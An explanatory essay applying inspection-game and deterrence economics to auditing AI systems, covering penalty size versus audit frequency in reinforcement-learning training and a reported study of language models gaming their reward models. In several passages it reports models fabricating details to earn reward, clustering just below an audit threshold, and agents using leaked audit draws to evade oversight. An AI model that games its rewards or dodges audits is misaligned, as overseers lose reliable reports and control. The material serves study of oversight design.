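Instead of binding herself, the manager could pay someone else for each false claim they find. In the inspection game, doubling the value of a catch halves the fabrication rate, from 20 to 10 percent in the clinic's case, and leaves the audit rate unchanged. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, describes the general pattern that when both sides try to outguess each other, each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. If checks are always accurate, no bonus can bring fabrication to zero, because with no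 false claims to find, the auditor would earn nothing for checking.

Paying for catches has other drawbacks. An auditor might report sound claims as false, but penalising false alarms makes auditing less attractive. In the earlier solver-auditor example, raising the false-alarm cost from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the share of honest answers from 75 to 60 percent. If the reviewer who confirms flags sometimes makes mistakes, a large enough bonus can make it worthwhile to audit every answer even when all are honest. For example, if the reviewer wrongly rejects 5 percent of honest answers, an audit costs 0.1, and false alarms cost the auditor nothing, any bonus above 2 is enough to make this worthwhile, though the auditor earns it entirely from mistaken rejections. A separate auditor could also collude with the writer.

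The number of catches is also a poor measure of how well an auditor is working. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that sees how many offenders its agent detects, but not how closely the agent monitors or how many people offend. Suppose checks are accurate, 10 percent of justifications contain a fabrication, and an auditor examines 40 percent of all justifications. It catches four fabrications per hundred justifications. It would catch just as many, with much less work, if it examined 10 percent and let fabrication rise to 40 percent. The paper shows that when several monitoring levels would produce the same count, the authority can obtain only the lowest. Raising the expected punishment can even weaken deterrence, because it lowers the highest level of monitoring the authority can obtain.

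Planted errors give the auditor something to find even when the writer is honest. The economist David Rahman showed that a principal can keep a monitor diligent by occasionally arranging violations to test it. In the clinic, the manager might pay a checker a bonus worth 50 afternoons of work for each false claim found. If the manager plants one false claim in each of a fifth of the justifications, a random check has a 2 percent chance of finding it, and the expected bonus just covers the checker's afternoon. If she plants five false claims at a time, she needs to alter only 4 percent of justifications to give the checker the same chance.

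The planted claims work only if the checker can't tell them from the writer's own, so somebody has to invent plausible false failure rates and attach convincing sources to them. Five plants in one justification will be easier to spot than one. The manager also has to record every plant so that she can remove it before anyone relies on it and avoid penalising an honest writer for it.

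## Frequent small penalties and rare large ones in training

If somebody carries out the checks reliably, the remaining decision is how heavy to make the penalty. For the clinic's decent monitor, a penalty of 3 with a check in every justification is equivalent under the deterrence condition to a penalty of 39 with a check in one in ten. The second rule takes a tenth of the work. Whether it deters an AI system equally well depends on how the penalty reaches the system, and the most direct route is training.

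### How a penalty changes a model

In training, a penalty affects a model's behavior only after it has been applied, whereas a fine can deter a person who has never paid one. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a program scores each of them, and the training algorithm compares each score with the average of the others. The difference is the response's *advantage*. If it is positive, the algorithm makes similar responses more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. A penalty is a lower score on a response that an audit has caught. The model doesn't need a description of the audit rule, unlike the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which read one before choosing a report.

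Suppose the developer who trains the clinic's writer samples eight justifications for the decent monitor. Four are honest and score 0.6 each. The other four contain an invented failure rate, and each scores 1 if nobody notices or −3 if an audit catches it.

| Justification | Advantage if no fabrication is caught | Advantage if one is caught |
|---|---|---|
| Each honest one | −0.23 | +0.34 |
| Each undetected fabrication | +0.23 | +0.80 |
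| The caught fabrication | – | −3.77 |

Catching one justification makes it much less likely, but also raises the probability of the three undetected fabrications, and by more than it raises that of the honest justifications. The model learns to be honest only because these updates add up over many groups. If the algorithm uses the scores unaltered, the average update follows the average score, so the deterrence condition still gives the direction of training.

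Becker's prediction that equal expected penalties deter equally carries over to training in the same way. Catching one fabrication in ten and lowering its score by 4 gives the same average push as catching one in a hundred and lowering its score by 40. But the individual pushes are very different, and a training run contains only a limited number of them.

### Why severity has limits

Economists have long studied how to trade the probability of a fine against its size, as Polinsky and Shavell (1979) do in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*. The most obvious limit on size is the offender's wealth, which also capped the payments in Border and Sobel's model. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) point out in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that people who own too little will commit harmful acts that a larger fine would have prevented.

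The risk that large fines create is another reason to limit them. Deterring everyone usually costs too much, so some people will offend anyway and risk a ruinous fine. *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (1989) counts the burden of that risk as a loss to society and shows that a fine below the maximum can then be best, even for acts that nobody wants to permit. Judges may also refuse to impose extreme fines, although the literature implicitly assumes they will cooperate, as Garoupa points out in *Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines when Courts Dislike Punishment*.

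Sometimes the evaluator can punish a false claim only by taking back what she gave. *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments* (Li, 2017) studies an employer who must choose among job applicants without using payments. If she discovers a false claim some months after hiring, she can fire the employee, but he keeps the wages he has earned. Li assumes that an inspection always reveals the truth and that the punishment takes away a fixed share c of the benefit.

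In the clinic, suppose an honest writer's request is accepted 60 percent of the time and a dishonest writer's always is. If the manager inspects a share q of cases and can take back a share c of a liar's gain, lying earns 1 − qc on average, so q must be at least 0.4/c to make lying no better than honesty. She needs to inspect 40 percent of cases if she can take back everything, and 80 percent if she can take back half. If she can take back only 30 percent, a liar still earns 0.7 when she inspects every case, which is more than the 0.6 an honest writer earns. She would then have to accept the most attractive claims no more than 86 percent of the time, or accept modest ones more often, and either change makes her decisions worse.

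These limits don't directly constrain a developer, because a model has no savings to exhaust and the developer can subtract any number from its score. But honest writers still lose more from mistaken checks as the penalty grows, and the training method can limit what a large penalty achieves.

### A field experiment on audits

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested how people respond to more frequent audits in over 600 village road projects in Indonesia. He raised the probability of a government audit from 4 to 100 percent in some villages. He measured missing money by comparing each village's reported spending with independent engineers' estimates of its road's cost. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, missing expenditures fell from 27.7 to 19.2 percent. Encouraging villagers to take part in the monitoring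 had little effect on average.

More audits clearly helped, but more than two-thirds of the losses remained even when an audit was certain. The auditors may have missed some losses, or officials may have expected a bad report to have few consequences. The experiment also can't separate the effects of certainty and severity, because if the punishment for a bad report stayed the same, raising the audit probability 25-fold also raised the expected punishment 25-fold.

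To separate the two, an experimenter has to lower the fine as the audit rate rises. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did this while training language models.

### What the reward models paid for

Wang and colleagues used small models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). During training, a reward model of similar size gave the responses their ordinary score. Two larger reward models provided a *gold score*, a proxy for true quality. *Rent* is the amount by which the ordinary score exceeds the gold score, both measured in standard deviations. A writer therefore earns rent when it raises its ordinary score without improving its answers. By the end of training, 41 to 66 percent of the gain in the ordinary score was rent, and the gold score had stopped rising.

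Neither ordinary reward model checked facts. To see what the trained models had learned from these reward models, the researchers asked them about 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that don't exist. One question was about the provisions of a fictitious Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act. An honest response would say that the model could not verify the item. The researchers also asked 300 questions about real facts.

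| Model and its reward model | Invented details about nonexistent things | Gave no answer to a real question | Answered a real question correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before this training | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama, before this training | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen, trained with the Qwen reward model | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama, trained with the Qwen reward model | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen, trained with the Llama reward model | 17% | 67% | 21% |
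| Llama, trained with the Llama reward model | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Both models already invented details most of the time, and the Qwen reward model made this worse. On their earlier outputs, it scored an invented answer 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than an admission of ignorance. This difference is a rare direct measurement of g, the gain from fabricating in the deterrence condition. The gold score for the same invented answers was 0.80 to 1.12 lower.

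Under the Llama reward model, the models mostly stopped fabricating, but they also stopped answering and typically explained how to look something up instead. A developer who counted only fabrications would have called this a success, although the Llama model trained this way answered just 2 percent of real questions correctly.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn to do what the reward model scores highly. The Llama reward model fits this account less well. It seems to have scored the untrained Llama model's inventions about 0.56 standard deviations above its honest admissions, yet training still reduced invention from 95 to 30 percent, perhaps because deflecting scored higher than either.

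Both reward models also failed to detect when a model agreed with a wrong answer that the user had suggested. They scored such answers about the same as others, and training left the habit roughly as common as before. This suggests that a reward model's failure to detect an error doesn't make the error more frequent unless the error also earns extra reward.

A habit as strong as the one under the Qwen reward model would be hard to correct with penalties alone, because the algorithm can only reinforce honesty if at least one of the sampled responses is honest. If a model fabricates 97 percent of the time on a given question, a group of eight responses has only a 22 percent chance of containing an honest one. If it fabricates 83 percent of the time, the chance is 77 percent. So it is probably better to start auditing before the habit takes hold.

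### The same expected fine at three audit rates

For the audit experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen model with the Qwen reward model. An unaudited response received its ordinary score. An audited one received

gold score − F × (rent above a tolerance).

The tolerance was the level of rent that 90 percent of responses stayed below before training. In this formula, F is the fine per unit of excess rent. The experimenters paired audit rates of 2, 5 and 20 percent with F values of 50, 20 and 5, so their product was always 1. Each combination had three training runs of 600 steps. The audit rate was fixed throughout, so it could not collapse as it did in one of Agarwal and colleagues' runs, where the auditor was also learning.

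Suppose the tolerance is 1 and a response has an ordinary score of 2 and a gold score of 0.5, so its rent is 1.5.

| Audit rate | F | Score if audited | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | −24.5 | 1.47 |
| 5% | 20 | −9.5 | 1.43 |
| 20% | 5 | −2.0 | 1.20 |

The average fine is 0.5 in every row. The average scores still differ because an audit also replaces the ordinary score with the gold one, which happens ten times as often at a 20 percent audit rate as at 2 percent.

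Because the audits used the gold score in training, Wang and colleagues needed another measure of success. They had two language models from a different family, Gemma 4, compare the trained model's responses to 300 prompts with its responses from before training. A win rate of 50 percent would mean no improvement. The *capture index* in the table is the share of the gain in the ordinary score that was rent.

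| Audits during training | F | Win rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| 2% at random | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| 5% at random | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| 20% at random | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| 5% at random, without fines | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Every response, without fines | 0 | 75.7% | −0.26 |

The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Under a decision rule fixed in advance, this counts as support for the view that the certainty of a penalty matters more than its severity. Rare audits with large penalties did only slightly better than no audits.

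Almost all of the rise came between audit rates of 2 and 5 percent, and going from 5 to 20 percent added only half a percentage point. The three runs at 5 percent also varied more than those at other rates. The experiment therefore gives good reason to avoid very rare audits but much less reason to go beyond 5 percent.

The rare severe fines reduced rent, halving the capture index to about the same level as the 5 percent audits did, as Becker would predict. The gold score was also nearly the same at the 2 and 5 percent audit rates (1.72 and 1.71), and reached 1.90 only at 20 percent. But the severe fines did not make the responses noticeably better in the judges' view. They may have discouraged rent while disrupting the rest of what the model was learning.

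The runs without fines help separate the effect of punishment from the effect of better information. At an audit rate of 5 percent, replacing the ordinary score with the gold score raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and adding fines raised it by another 2.9. Wang and colleagues infer that deterrence accounts for most of the effect. That inference is reasonable at 5 percent, but they didn't run audits without fines at 20 percent, where the gold score entered training four times as often and may explain more of the gain.

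The level at which the expected fine is held constant still matters. In pilot runs of 150 steps, an expected fine of 0.1 removed 17 percent of the difference in rent between no audits and full gold scoring, 0.3 removed 20 percent and 1 removed 44 percent.

These audits scored whole responses and didn't trace individual claims. The scores came from larger reward models, which can themselves be wrong about facts. The penalties applied to anything the ordinary reward model scored too highly, including formatting, which accounted for about a third of the excess reward in the runs without audits. The researchers didn't ask the audited models their questions about nonexistent things, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalties reduced fabrication. The audited model had only 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the systems people consult today.

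### Why a rare fine makes a noisy lesson

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. Each training step used 512 responses, eight for each of 64 prompts. An audit rate of 2 percent covers about 10 of these, and a rate of 20 percent covers about 102. At the start of training, only a tenth of responses exceed the tolerance, so the audits in each step lead to about one fine at the lower rate and ten at the higher one.

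That one fine can dominate the step. The most negative advantage in the runs was −28.7 with 2 percent audits, −7.5 with 20 percent audits and −1.3 without audits. If the response in the earlier example belongs to a group in which all eight responses would otherwise score 2, the severe fine gives it an advantage of −26.5 and each of the other seven +3.8. With the mild fine, the figures are −4 and about +0.6. The other seven may contain just as much rent and gain only because the audit checked something else.

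Over many steps, these accidental rewards cancel out, but they take longer to do so when fines are rare. If a response has x units of rent above the tolerance, it pays a fine of Fx with probability q. When qF is 1, the average fine is x and its standard deviation is

x × √((1 − q)/q).

This comes to 7x at an audit rate of 2 percent, 4.4x at 5 percent and 2x at 20 percent. To estimate the average fine equally precisely, the algorithm would need about twelve times as many responses at 2 percent as at 20 percent, and slightly more audits in total.

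How precisely the model learns the lesson therefore depends mainly on the number of audits. A developer who trains a model on scores alone can't save work by auditing less and fining more, as Becker's policeman could, because the model learns from the fines it receives. A person who knows the rule can be deterred even if it is rarely enforced, and a model that reads and understands the rule might be too.

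### When a larger penalty adds no force

Some widely used training methods also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. Wang and colleagues left this step out. Dividing this way has a large effect on penalties, and one can work out that effect without an experiment.

Suppose seven of eight responses have the same score and the eighth scores D less. The eighth is 7D/8 below the group's average, and the standard deviation is D√7/8, so the eighth is √7, or about 2.65, standard deviations below the average whatever D is. A penalty of 50 then changes the model no more than a penalty of 5. If the other seven scores vary, a larger penalty does have more effect at first, but the response can never be more than √7 standard deviations below the average.

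Because the effect of each penalty is capped, rare large penalties deter less than frequent small ones with the same expected value. A model that is penalized a tenth as often gets about a tenth of the total correction, and the developer can't make up the difference by increasing the penalty.

The same division also magnifies small gains. Suppose the eighth response contains an undetected fabrication and earns 0.4 more than seven identical honest ones. Its reward is 2.65 standard deviations above the average, and if the fabrication were caught, its reward would be equally far below. Training therefore discourages fabrication only if audits catch it more than half the time, however large the penalty. An audit that checks one of ten claims catches a lone fabrication at most a tenth of the time.

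This example is extreme because real scores vary for many other reasons. If the gain from fabricating is 0.4 times the ordinary spread of scores, the required detection probability falls to roughly 13 percent, which is still more than checking one claim in ten can provide. A developer who relies on single checks should therefore either skip the division or use the standard deviation of the whole step. With 512 responses, the cap rises from 2.65 to about 22.6, which allows a heavy penalty but also the noise that comes with it.

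### Random audits and a threshold the model can learn

Wang and colleagues also tried *targeted* audits. They scored every response with a second reward model from the other family, and audited those where the first model's score exceeded the second's by more than a fixed threshold. They set the threshold to select 5 percent of responses before training, with F at 20.

The targeted audits reached a win rate of 73.1 percent, compared with 70.9 percent for random audits at a 5 percent audit rate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The targeted rule also used more audits than planned. As training changed the model's responses, the two reward models disagreed more often, and the audit rate rose to 8.2 percent. For every thousand audits, the win rate rose by about 0.28 percentage points with random audits and 0.26 with targeted ones.

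This equality holds only for random audits at a rate of 5 percent. The same calculation gives about 0.1 points per thousand audits at 2 percent and 0.08 at 20 percent. The comparison also doesn't keep the expected fine equal for each response, because a response above the threshold was certain to be audited but would have had only a 1 in 20 chance under the random rule.

A model that can anticipate an audit rule with a fixed threshold will tend to stay just below that threshold. Wang and colleagues took this idea partly from a 2026 theory paper by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden on random oversight of AI agents that can conceal things. Taxpayers' incomes similarly cluster just under the point where a higher tax rate begins.

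Responses can cluster just below the threshold without the model planning it. If training penalises responses just above the threshold and never those just below it, responses just below it become more common. To look for this clustering, the researchers estimated how many responses would fall just below the threshold without it. They found 3.7 percent more than expected under targeted audits and 0.1 percent more under random ones. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, so this is only a first hint. The audit rate rose, so the model certainly didn't escape the audits on a large scale.

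Random audits have no threshold, but they fail if the writer can find out which responses will be audited. *Blindfold* (2026) concludes that, for AI agents, the outcome of the draw must stay hidden until the agent has committed to an action. In the software tested, the agent could get leaked information about the draw without giving anything up, and an agent told what to look for broke the audit's guarantee. Making a separate draw for each of the agent's calls restored the guarantee.

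Wang and colleagues' random audits selected every response with the same probability. If a developer instead audits only medical questions, for instance because they are the easiest to verify, the topic of a question reveals whether the response could be audited. The model could learn to be accurate about blood-pressure monitors and continue to invent failure rates for printers.
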